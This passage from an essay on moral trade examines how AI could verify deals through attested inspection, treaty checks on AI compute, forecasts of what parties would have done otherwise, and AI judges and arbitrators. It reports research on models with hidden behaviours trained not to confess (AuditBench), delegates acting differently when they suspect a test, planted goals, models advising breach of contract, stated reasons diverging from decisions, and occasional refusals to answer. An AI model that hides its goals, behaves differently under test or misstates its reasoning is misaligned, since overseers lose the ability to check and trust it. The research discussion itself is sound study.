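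An answer took about 11 seconds if it needed no rewriting and about 40 if it did. Attestation added less than 0.2 percent to the running time. A purely cryptographic method takes around five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) with a model of similar size. A 5 percent leak would be far too much for weapons designs, though an inspector that can say only yes or no could leak much less than these models, which wrote free text. The prototype also does not address attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use.

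The need for secrecy can prevent a deal from being made at all. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that each side send an AI agent into secure hardware to bargain. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes the whole session if they don't. Suppose an invention is worth 40 to an inventor working alone and 100 with the investor's help. If the inventor stays silent, the inventor gets 40 and the investor gets nothing. In the model, the agents split the extra 60 evenly, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

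Two parties to a moral trade could use the same method to find out whether a deal exists without revealing how much each would give up for it. The result is a theorem about a simplified market, though, and it assumes that the agents mostly do what their owners want. It also puts a ceiling on how valuable a secret can be. The owners can split a secret among several hardware providers so that stealing it takes *k* of them working together. If each provider's part in the theft has a chance *p* of detection, and each thief pays a penalty C if any part is detected, the secret is safe up to a value of

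k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With three providers and a 50% chance of detection, this comes to 21 times the penalty. The condition is the same as for the bond, but applied to the companies that run the hardware. That protection may be enough for most inventions, but no company could pay a large enough penalty to protect a secret that would let one country dominate the rest.

The agents also have to believe that they are somewhere safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt told them they had no secure hardware and 0.45 when it told them they did. A simulated attestation that passed raised the average only to 0.47, and one that failed cut it to 0.09. The passing result made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reveal more than twice as much, but GPT-4o revealed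 much less. How agents respond to an attestation matters less for inspections, where people can check it themselves before they let the AI in.

### Checking a treaty on AI

Much of the recent work on inspection concerns agreements about AI itself, such as a rule that developers must test powerful models before releasing them widely. Baker and colleagues give a detailed plan for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would need to establish that each side did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A sensible cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, they have about a 30 percent chance of catching such a cheat.

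The plan has six layers of checks, and each could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | What it provides | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Probably possible to get around; may require replacing existing chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
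| Power meters and other sensors | Signs that chips did more than the declared work | Can be added to existing chips; analysis unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent stories | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's help | Has precedents; hard for third parties to check |

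The human methods are the closest to ready because so many people work on large AI systems. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require the AI systems doing this engineering to report breaches too, although people could remove that behaviour.

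The technical methods need more research and a lot of equipment. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions within months and more robust ones in a few years.

Later work has filled in parts of the plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the easiest starting point is data that cloud companies already collect for business reasons, such as chip-hours and power draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The device is still a schematic design. Researchers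 have also begun to collect test data on cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia chips, including chips that were secretly training a model while supposedly serving users.

Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors whose memory the parties can wipe, much like Bostrom and Shulman's inspector. Unlike a fixed test, an AI auditor could follow up on what it found. In 2025, they were unsure when AI would be capable and reliable enough for this. Models have become much more capable since, so reliability and security now look like the bigger obstacles.

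Adding layers also raises the risk of accusing an honest party. Suppose each layer catches half of all breaches and wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest parties. Three independent layers catch 87.5 percent of breaches but accuse 5.9 percent of honest parties. If cheating gains a party 100 and every accused party loses its bond, going from one layer to three lowers the smallest bond that deters cheating from 208 to 123, but raises an honest party's expected loss from 4.2 to 7.2. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before any party loses its bond. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification and moving on to more intrusive checks if doubts remain.

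### What an inspector can't find or settle

Even a perfect inspector can only check the sites it knows about, so the fingerprinting device doesn't help with data centres that a country never declared. Infrared images can reveal the heat from a hidden data centre, but Baker and colleagues warn that satellites would struggle to find one underwater. Splitting the work among many small sites also makes the work harder to detect.

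Tracking chips from the factory onwards would help, though it would be hard to account for all those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines such methods for specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer chips could also be used to break a treaty.

Hidden computing power also becomes more dangerous with time. Suppose inspectors miss 5 percent of a country's computing power, and the amount needed to build a forbidden system halves every year. After a little over four years, the hidden 5 percent can do what once took the country's entire supply. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit of this kind can hold forever. They think verification could give other countries time to prepare defences, and that limits on making chips could provide more time, at a high cost.

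Even poor inspections might prevent a secret build-up. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree to share 10,000 units of resources, and an 8 percent chance of ruin is enough to deter the stronger side from breaking the deal. Inspectors who would find only one hidden programme in five could create that much risk, as long as they found it early enough for the other side to respond.

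Some promises would be hard to check even with every site open and every file decrypted. Suppose one government gives up its claim to distant star systems in exchange for another's promise never to create digital minds that suffer. An inspector then finds a billion copies of a program that learns by avoiding penalties. Bostrom and Shulman argue that existing learning methods, placed in a simulated body, could meet most of the behavioural tests that scientists use for pain in animals. They add that such a program might lack whatever internal features matter, and that people disagree widely about what makes a system conscious. Even if the inspector described exactly how the program works and both governments accepted the description, they could still disagree about whether the promise had been broken.

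They could instead ban something measurable, such as penalties above a certain strength. The inspector could then tell whether a government had obeyed the ban, but a government could obey it and still create minds that suffer, or break it without hurting anyone.

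## Checking what each side would have done anyway

A perfect inspector could tell Victoria that Paul ate no meat last year, but not whether he would have eaten any without their deal. That is why Ord thinks contract law is "powerless" here. If Paul was going to give up meat anyway, he keeps his promise, so there is no breach to punish and no reason to take his bond.

"Powerless" may be slightly too strong. Paul could sign a statement that he has no plans to give up meat, and a court could punish him if old emails showed he was lying. But Paul may not know what he would have done without the trade, and Ord adds that this becomes harder to judge when people know Paul is interested in moral trade and many trades concern vegetarianism.

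### What a doubtful default costs

Suppose a year without meat is worth $1,000 to Victoria if Paul would otherwise have eaten it. The deal costs her $300, after she allows for the good her donation does. If Paul would certainly have gone on eating meat, she gains $700. If he had a 60 percent chance of stopping anyway, she gains only

0.4 × $1,000 − $300 = $100.

She has lost six-sevenths of her gain even though Paul kept his word. If the chance that he would have stopped anyway is above 70 percent, she should turn the deal down.

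Long deals make this worse. Suppose Paul has a 10 percent chance each year of permanently giving up meat on his own. The deal then has a 90 percent chance of changing what he eats in the first year, but only a 35 percent chance in the tenth. From the twelfth year on, Victoria pays more than she gets. The deal may also change Paul himself, since Ord suggests that moral trade can get people into the habit of acting compassionately. Victoria would welcome that, but she could end up paying for a diet that Paul would now keep without being paid.

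With strangers, she has to worry about who accepts. Suppose 12 out of every 100 meat-eaters are about to give up meat anyway. If she offers $300 to anyone who gives it up for a year, all 12 will accept, and so will perhaps 8 of the other 88. So 60 percent of the people she pays would have stopped anyway, compared with 12 percent of all meat-eaters. Economists call this adverse selection. Offering less doesn't solve the problem. At $120, the 12 still accept, but perhaps only 3 of the others do, and her average gain per deal falls from $100 to $80.

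### Forecasts from past records

An AI enforcer could try to use Paul's shopping records, messages and past choices to estimate what he would have done without the trade, and the parties could set the price to match. But so far AI is much better at predicting what people like Paul do on average than what Paul himself would do.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models given one person's answers to over 500 questions. In 19 studies, the people and their twins answered the same new questions. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a measure where random answers scored 0.629. Models given only basic facts such as age, income and political party scored 0.746. Across people, the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the real ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt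 and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that twins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differs from the average. Newer models improved some scores but did not reliably fix this weakness.

Records of what people did may be more useful than their survey answers. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. It correctly predicted the type of the next major event, such as a marriage or a job change, 61.6 percent of the time. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the best older method. But its predictions of when a particular kind of event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average. An error that large could decide whether Victoria buys four years of vegetarianism or none. The model was fairly small, so a larger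 one might do better.

Paul could also game the forecast by telling everyone how much he loves steak. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models predict people's choices in a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Sometimes players announced a choice they hadn't made in any earlier round of that game. They followed through 40 percent of the time, but models that read the announcement put the chance at 69 percent. The models predicted just as well overall when they saw only the players' past choices, so an enforcer should probably give much more weight to Paul's receipts than to his messages. Paul could still buy steaks to influence the forecast, but that would cost him money.

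Forecasts of defaults are also hard to check, because once Paul signs, nobody sees what he would have done otherwise. A large market could turn away one applicant in ten at random and track what those people do. In the example of the $300 offer, about 60 percent of them would give up meat anyway, which would show buyers that most of their payments change nothing. The market would have to bar the people it turned away from applying again, or they might keep eating meat in the hope of being paid later. This test measures only an average, which is enough for someone who buys from thousands of people but not for a trade between two friends or two governments.

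### Plans registered in advance

Each party could instead tell the enforcer its plans before anyone proposes a deal. Rebecca might file a sealed list of her planned donations every January. If Christopher approaches her in June, the enforcer can open the list and check whether she had planned to give $1,000 to the gun rights charity.

The list is good evidence only if Rebecca wasn't expecting an offer when she wrote it, or if she risked something by lying. The enforcer could make lying risky by holding her to the plan whenever no deal comes along. Someone who preferred Oxfam might then have to send $1,000 to a gun rights group. The list should cover all of her giving. That would help with a trick that worried critics of DuelGood, in which a donor who always meant to support two charities puts only half of the money through the site. But holding people to their plans would be absurd in Paul's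 case, since the enforcer would have to make him eat meat whenever nobody paid him to stop.

If people know in advance which period will count as their default, they can change what they do during it. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that rewards emission cuts in developing countries, gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that some factories raised their refrigerant output in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines. Other factories got too few credits as a result, and the errors may have cancelled out.

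An enforcer could choose the baseline period at random from the years before anyone discussed payment. That would be hard to manipulate, but older periods are weaker evidence of what the party would do now.

### Looking inside an AI delegate

If AI delegates did the parties' shopping and negotiating, the enforcer could test what Paul's delegate would have done without a deal, which it can't do with Paul himself. It could run a copy of the delegate from the same starting point, in a simulation where nobody offers a deal, and see whether the copy orders meat.

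Researchers have tried a simpler version in games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. Rivals may not want to reveal that much, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to agents that can see only part of each other's workings.

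AI delegates may also be easier to predict than people. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from some of its answers and uses that belief to predict the rest. This explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in highly capable models' choices, but much less for weaker models. The digital twins' correlation of 0.20 means they explained about 4 percent of the variation, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

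The simulation is good evidence only if the enforcer simulates the same delegate that would act in real life, and that delegate behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Paul must also leave the decision to the delegate, because if he can overrule it at dinner, its goals are weak evidence of what he will eat.

Paul might also hide his delegate's real goals. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, built for testing inspection methods. An AI investigator's success at uncovering these behaviours depended heavily on how the developers had trained them into the models, and the behaviours were harder to find in models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

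Paul might not need to hide anything. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies how to give an AI agent an extra goal so that anyone who threatens the agent has a less harmful target. Paul could misuse this idea by giving his delegate a real taste for beef just before Victoria makes an offer. The enforcer would inspect the delegate and correctly report that it would buy beef without a deal. To catch this, the enforcer would need a record of how the delegate's goals had changed and why.

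### Taking up meat in order to stop

Giving a delegate a taste for beef raises a version of Ord's worry that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He replied that this would hardly make things worse overall, because buyers who believed their offers did harm would stop making them.

This reply is stronger for moral trade than for ordinary trade. Victoria cares about animals wherever they are, so she has a reason to count any extra meat-eating that her offers cause. But she may never see it. In the example of the $300 offer, 20 people sign up and 8 of them change what they eat. If the offer also leads 9 vegetarians to start eating meat while they wait for a buyer, animals are worse off, but Victoria's records show 20 people who kept their promises.

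Even buyers who understand the incentives may keep paying. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) models a forest whose owner can cut it down or sell it to a conservationist. If the conservationist were certain to buy soon, the owner would leave the forest standing and wait, and the conservationist would then have no need to buy yet. So in equilibrium the conservationist buys only some of the time, and the owner sometimes cuts the forest down.

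A simple version with made-up numbers shows what this does to incentives. Cutting is worth 100 to the owner, a sale is worth 150, and she values next year's money at 0.9 times this year's. Let *b* be the chance that the buyer pays next year. She is indifferent between cutting now and waiting when

100 = 0.9 × (150*b* + 100(1 − *b*)),

which makes *b* about 22 percent. If she builds a road that raises the value of cutting to 120, *b* rises to 44 percent. She has doubled her chance of a sale by making the forest more profitable to destroy. Harstad finds that the owner has a strong incentive to do this, and none to make the forest more worth conserving.

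This is a problem for Ord's reply. The buyer might wish nobody had ever offered to pay for forests, but once the road exists, buying this forest can still be better than losing it.

### What carbon credits bought

Carbon markets show on a large scale what happens when people pay for a change from a claimed baseline. A seller earns credits for the gap between its actual emissions and an estimate of what it would have emitted without the scheme. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The project types covered account for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. The paper estimates that less than 16 percent of these credits represented real cuts.

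| Project type | Credits matched by real cuts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | None detected | Wind farms with credits were no less profitable than those without |
| Forest management (US) | None detected | Owners enrolled land they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF₆ | 16% | Plants made more waste gas |
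| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Baselines assumed unrealistic forest loss |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Plants made more waste gas |

Some of these failures involve factual trust. In one Indian project, 40 percent of households with a new stove kept using the old one, which an inspector could have noticed. The American forests are a purer case of a false default. The scheme often compared each forest with the regional average, but the owners who joined had been cutting fewer trees than average for decades. Like the 12 meat-eaters who were about to give up meat anyway, they could collect payment without changing anything.

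The chemical plants did what Ord's meat-eater does. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a 2015 study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, SF₆. Before the credits, one plant made 2 units of waste SF₆ for every 100 units it could sell. In 2008–2010, when it could earn credits, it made 16.9. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. In an earlier paper, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, he found that plants in developing countries made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. These plants probably were right that they would not have destroyed the gas without payment, but the payment then gave them a reason to make more of it.

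Ord's reply predicts that the offers would stop, and some did. The European Union restricted credits from industrial gas projects in 2011, and two large certifiers, Verra and the Gold Standard, stopped accepting wind farms in most countries. But Probst and colleagues note that newer schemes, such as the Global Carbon Council, accept them. The harm before buyers withdrew may also have been large. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of the credits from the Kyoto Protocol scheme that covered the Russian plants were unlikely to represent extra cuts. Because buyers could use these credits in place of cuts at home, the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

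That is evidence against Ord's view that such trade would hardly make things worse, though not all of it applies to moral trade. A government that needs a credit to meet a legal target can use a worthless one just as well. Victoria, however, wants fewer animals to suffer and would stop donating if she learned that Paul was cheating her. If he does cheat her, her donation still helps the poor. The deal between Rebecca and Christopher is closer to the carbon case, because if one of them lies, the other gives up a real gift in exchange for a false promise.

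Better prediction could prevent some of these failures, and much of it would not take extraordinary foresight. The forest owners' logging history was available, and the plant's old waste rate would have been a sensible limit on its credits. An AI enforcer could gather such data cheaply for every project and choose the assumptions itself instead of leaving them to the sellers. It would still be hard to determine what each seller would have done anyway. Probst and colleagues compared two sets of hindsight estimates for the same 26 forest projects. In one set, 10.5 percent of the credits were real, and in the other, 18.5 percent. The correlation between their project-by-project results was only 0.4.

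Counterfactual trust should matter less in some deals between great powers. If the United States and China agree to share resources that either would otherwise try to seize, neither has much reason to think the other would have shared them anyway. A promise about what to do with distant star systems is harder to judge. Forethought notes that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement, which gives each side a reason to misstate its plans. Governments have no record of using star systems, so an enforcer would have to rely on their stated plans and the goals of their AI systems, and a government could choose both with the bargain in mind.

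## Interpreting the agreement and ruling on disputes

Suppose two governments sign the deal to trade distant star systems for a promise never to create digital minds that suffer. Forty years later, engineers build a kind of mind neither government had imagined, and someone has to decide whether the promise covers it.

Ordinary contracts have the same problem. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a music hall that burned down after someone had hired it, and a contract whose price depended on a list that later stopped being published. Contracts have such gaps because the parties didn't think of the possibility, chose not to spell it out, or knew they disagreed and left the point open so that they could sign. Moral trades seem especially prone to this last kind of gap, since the parties start out with different moral views. For example, two governments could agree to promote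 "a flourishing society" because the phrase is vague enough to cover the different societies they have in mind.

A term like "cruelty" is also hard to turn into code. A program can check whether a hen has 750 square centimetres of space, but it can't identify cruelty from a list of forbidden acts, because a surgeon and a torturer may make the same cut. Whether the cut is cruel depends on why they make it, what else they could have done and what the animal feels. "A flourishing society" is even harder to encode, because people disagree about what it includes and how much each part counts.

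Courts routinely apply vague terms. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), the most common legal test of someone's behaviour is whether it was "reasonable". What counts as reasonable depends on context and on assumptions that people rarely state. Many scholars warn that it may also vary between demographic groups, in which case the choice of judge matters even when everyone accepts the rule.

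Leaving out the judge is also risky. In 2016, thousands of people invested about $150 million of the digital currency ether in the DAO, a fund run by a program instead of managers. Under the fund's terms, the program's code took priority over any description of it in words. The code let investors withdraw their share, but it sent the money before reducing their balance. Someone wrote a program that withdrew the same share repeatedly before the balance changed, and took roughly a third of the fund without breaking the code's rules. Most of the people running the Ethereum network then agreed to rewrite its records and return the money, while a minority refused and kept the old records going as a separate currency. So people ended up interpreting the agreement anyway, in a hurry and without an agreed procedure.

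Bostrom and Shulman think AI could carry out complex deals that depend on subjective judgement and would be difficult to write as legal contracts. The parties would build a treaty bot, an AI that enforces their agreement and decides what counts as cruelty as cases come up. For many purposes, the bot would need at least human-level ability. Bostrom and Shulman add that this would give the parties more to bargain over without necessarily making bargaining easier.

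They also expect AI to help with treaties that fail today because nobody can define a breach objectively. They are more cautious about ethics, religion and politics. If an AI concluded that a religion's core factual claims were false, believers might reject the AI and demand one built to agree with them.

### Restoring the original judge

An AI judge that keeps learning for forty years could come to understand "suffering" differently from the system both governments approved. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which asks how an institution could keep the same goals for a very long time, suggests storing the approved system and starting a fresh copy whenever a case is unclear. Before being stored, the system would spend a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose goals it was meant to serve. It could also hold a large amount of data about them to help it predict what they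 would have thought. The Bible, by contrast, contains too little information for anyone to work out its writers' views on later technologies.

A fresh copy of the AI has had no time for its values to drift, but it knows nothing about the past forty years. Someone has to brief it, and how they do so could determine its ruling. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting several copies and giving each one the facts and arguments in a different order. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the case. If a copy's answer depends on which argument it heard first, the process has gone wrong. Another check is to give a less-informed copy a short, accurate summary of what the better-informed copies concluded. If the less-informed copy is confident that the others have broken a rule it never wanted broken, their values may have drifted.

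If the copies still disagree, the institution could choose an option that is not ideal but definitely not catastrophic, and keep the troublesome argument away from its AI systems in future. This suits an institution with one set of aims better than a deal between two rivals. Banning the new minds until the copies agree would protect the government that gave up its star systems, but the other government might lose something valuable for centuries. Allowing them would shift the risk to the first government. The two sides need to settle in advance which of them loses out if the copies can't agree, and the terms of the deal should reflect that.

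Talking through edge cases before signing would also expose disagreements that vague wording had hidden, and some deals would collapse as a result. Constantly resetting minds could also be seriously wrong if AI systems matter morally, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, and it would then be an awkward way to enforce a promise about the treatment of digital minds.

### Ava and Ben's bet

Forethought's essay on early agreements gives an example in which an AI settles a question in moral philosophy. Ava is very motivated to do good if moral realism is true (roughly, if there are facts about how to do good), while Ben's moral motivation doesn't depend on this. Resources therefore matter much more to Ava if realism is true, so both can gain from a deal in which Ben pays Ava if the AI concludes that realism is true and Ava pays Ben if it doesn't.

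Ava and Ben could have an AI model decide who won, since few pairs of people have a wise friend they would both trust with this. They would choose a model, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They would also agree on the exact question, the date to ask it, and tests of fairness, openness and rigour that the model must pass first. On that date, the model would review the state of the debate, do its own reasoning, and either rule for Ava or Ben or cancel the deal.

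Forethought gives numbers for a similar bet, about whether a totalist view (roughly, that twice as many happy lives are twice as good) is correct. Ava and Ben both put the chance at 10 percent. Ava thinks each unit of resources does 100 times as much good if the view is correct, while Ben values a unit the same either way. Each starts with 50 units. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his if the view is correct, and that Ava will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. The bet raises Ava's expected score from 545 to about 1,040 and Ben's from 50 to 50.4.

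These figures assume the judge is always right. If it were wrong 1 time in 100, Ben would lose by taking the bet, because most wrong rulings would go against him. He could ask for a higher price, though. The table gives the lowest payment he should accept, and Ava's gain at that price, for judges that are equally likely to get either answer wrong.

| Chance of a wrong ruling | Lowest payment to Ben | Rise in Ava's expected score |
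|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 | 495 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 466 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 435 |
| 25% | 21.4 | 318 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 0 |

The bet can work even if the AI judge is fairly unreliable, as long as both sides know how unreliable it is. They can't easily find that out for a question like moral realism, because nobody has a set of similar questions with known answers to test the judge on.

Forethought concedes that choosing the model and the prompt becomes a negotiation. At the original price, winning instead of losing is worth 56 units to either side. Wording that raised the chance of a ruling for Ava by 10 percentage points would shift 5.6 units from Ben to her on average, which is fourteen times what Ben expected to gain from the bet. Ava would like to ask the model whether the view is more likely to be true than false, while Ben would prefer to ask whether anyone has established that it is true.

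The two people making a bet also have to choose between an existing model and a future one. If the model already exists, either of them can ask it the question privately, and only the one who likes the answer will still want to bet. A future model avoids this problem, but they have to choose it before anyone has seen how it behaves. Bostrom and Shulman see an opportunity in this kind of ignorance, because people who are confident in their own views have reason to support a more accurate way of settling questions before it becomes clear whose views it will favour.

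Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracts include "Choice of Model" clauses, which would name the model, the software around it and the prompting method. The parties could name a panel of models and say what happens if the models disagree. They would also need to say whether a later version may replace the one they chose. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names no version should cover later ones. That default seems risky for a bet between rival moral views, since an update could change how the model rules even if nobody had planted a hidden loyalty in it.

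Parties who run the chosen model before signing can see how it would fill each gap in the agreement. Arbel and Hoffman expect this to leave fewer accidental gaps, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to interpret. One party may have said nothing because it was happy with the model's reading, while the other may have disliked it and kept quiet, hoping the case would never come up.

### How well AI fills gaps

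Arbel and Hoffman also tested how well AI models fill gaps in ordinary contracts. They took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, and described a dispute that depended on the hidden clause. In one dispute, an agency had booked an artist for a show, the artist got hurt, and the show never took place. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers about whether the agency should still get its commission. (It should, because the hidden clause denied it the commission only if its own gross negligence had stopped the show.)

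Across the three disputes, 465 members of the public were right 55 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent for 48 lawyers and judges and 88 percent for six leading AI models. The models were much worse at some details. In 84 runs, a model correctly answered that the buyer must pay a bottle maker for unwanted stock, but none of those runs correctly answered a follow-up question about what price the maker could charge.

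Much of the models' success came from predicting what contracts usually contain. They scored 68 percent without being given the contract. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models scored 60 percent. Similarly, in a larger test on 119 recent contracts, the models recovered 94 percent of the hidden clauses that followed the usual legal or market practice, but only 60 percent of those that reversed it.

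Arbel and Hoffman note that 60 percent still beats every group of people they tested, but the comparison isn't fair because the lawyers' 59 percent came from the original contracts. The 60 percent figure is well above the 25 percent that guessing would give. Few people have ever signed a moral trade, so most of its terms would be unusual, and 60 percent is probably the better guide.

Some of the hardest cases already involve people with different customs. Arbel and Hoffman cite one in which an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed about whether a Passover booking included a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform practice differ on the second Seder. Arbel and Hoffman think that a model could easily miss such context, and that a court should use a model in unusual, one-off deals only if the parties have asked for it.

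The results also weaken the case for consulting several copies of a judge. If the six models had erred independently, all six would have been right on about 53 of the 119 contracts, and they would almost never have all been wrong on the same one. Instead, all six were right on 87 and all six were wrong on 5. Restored copies of a single system would probably share even more of their mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

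Even the best scores on this test are little evidence of how well an AI would rule on the new digital minds. Arbel and Hoffman could check the answers because the parties had written the missing clause. If two governments never considered a case, there may be no fact about what they agreed.

### AI as judge and arbitrator

Other researchers have asked models to decide whole cases. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had considered a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges' decisions changed with how sympathetic the defendant was, while GPT-4o's changed with precedent, as law students' decisions had in the earlier experiment. According to Tech.co's *AI Judges Influenced by Legal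 Precedent, Not Sympathy*, the model followed precedent in over 90 percent of cases and the students did so in 85 percent.

Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), describes prompts that asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule or told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

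In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment, which tested how human judges and AI models decide which state or country's law applies to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models were consistent and made none. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks this strength may also be a weakness, since good judging takes more than applying rules. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its decision.

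Rivals might see the model's indifference to sympathy as an advantage. Neither government would want to lose its star systems because the other had told a more moving story. But GPT-4o had precedents to follow, whereas the first disputes over moral trades would have hardly any. The judge would have to decide which earlier cases were similar enough to matter, and the two sides might disagree about that because of their moral views. For example, a vegetarian might compare a new farming method to kicking a dog, while a farmer might compare it to building a fence.

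AI has only begun to rule on real disputes. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* that it would offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI drafts a recommended award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. In a fact sheet the month before, the association claimed savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. By March 2026, the AI arbitrator had not issued an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so those savings were still estimates. Such cases are a much easier place to start than disputes about cruelty, because both sides share a legal system and mostly care about money.

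### Which model, which wording, which advocate

Models can give very different advice on whether to keep a promise. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models the same cases of "efficient breach", in which breaking a contract and paying compensation leaves the breaker better off than keeping it. One model recommended breach 3.9 percent of the time, and another recommended it every time. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some recommend breach more often and others less often. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI.

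In the same study, the models became more willing to advise breach when a contract fixed the compensation in advance, by 8.9 percentage points on average. They seem to have treated the promise as something a party could buy its way out of. This is worrying for bonds, because an AI delegate that treated a bond the same way might forfeit it whenever breaking the deal was worth more than the bond. The parties should therefore say whether forfeiting the bond ends the matter or they still have to keep the promise.

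A model's ruling can also change with the wording of the question. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five difficult legal questions to GPT-4.1 in thousands of slightly different phrasings. By Arbel and Hoffman's calculation, rewording changed the verdict at most 3 percent of the time for two questions and 2 to 9 percent of the time for a third. For the other two, the verdict was close to a coin toss. Choi did not let the model reason before answering, which may have made its verdicts less stable. People are not obviously better. On everyday questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was about as far from the average human answer as the models' answers were.

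But a human arbitrator usually hears a case once, while a party with access to the model could try thousands of phrasings and submit the one that got the most favorable ruling. Agreeing on the wording before a dispute arises would prevent some of this. The parties could also have the model answer hundreds of neutral rewordings and accept a ruling only if nearly all the answers agreed. This would detect a model whose rulings changed with the wording, but not one that was consistently biased.

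Skilled advocates could also sway the judge's ruling. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates of differing ability try to persuade 20 judge set-ups, which all receive identical prompts and must name a winner. The parties could run a similar test before choosing a judge, giving each side the better advocate in turn. If the winner changed with the advocate, a richer party could gain an advantage by paying for better arguments.

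Models can also favour certain kinds of people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models see victims as more moral and defer too much to prestige. The models did modestly better than people in some respects, but they showed an elevated bias towards victims, and results differed between models and between runs. Some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer. An AI judge biased towards victims might favour whichever side could present itself as the injured party.

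Evidence on political even-handedness is more limited. Arbel and Hoffman gave readers one of two versions of the cancelled show, with the same relevant contract terms. One version had a progressive hip-hop artist, and the other had a country singer whose songs play at Republican rallies. The researchers had predicted that readers would favour a party who shared their politics, but the results didn't fit. The researchers suspect that readers gave the answers they thought they ought to give.

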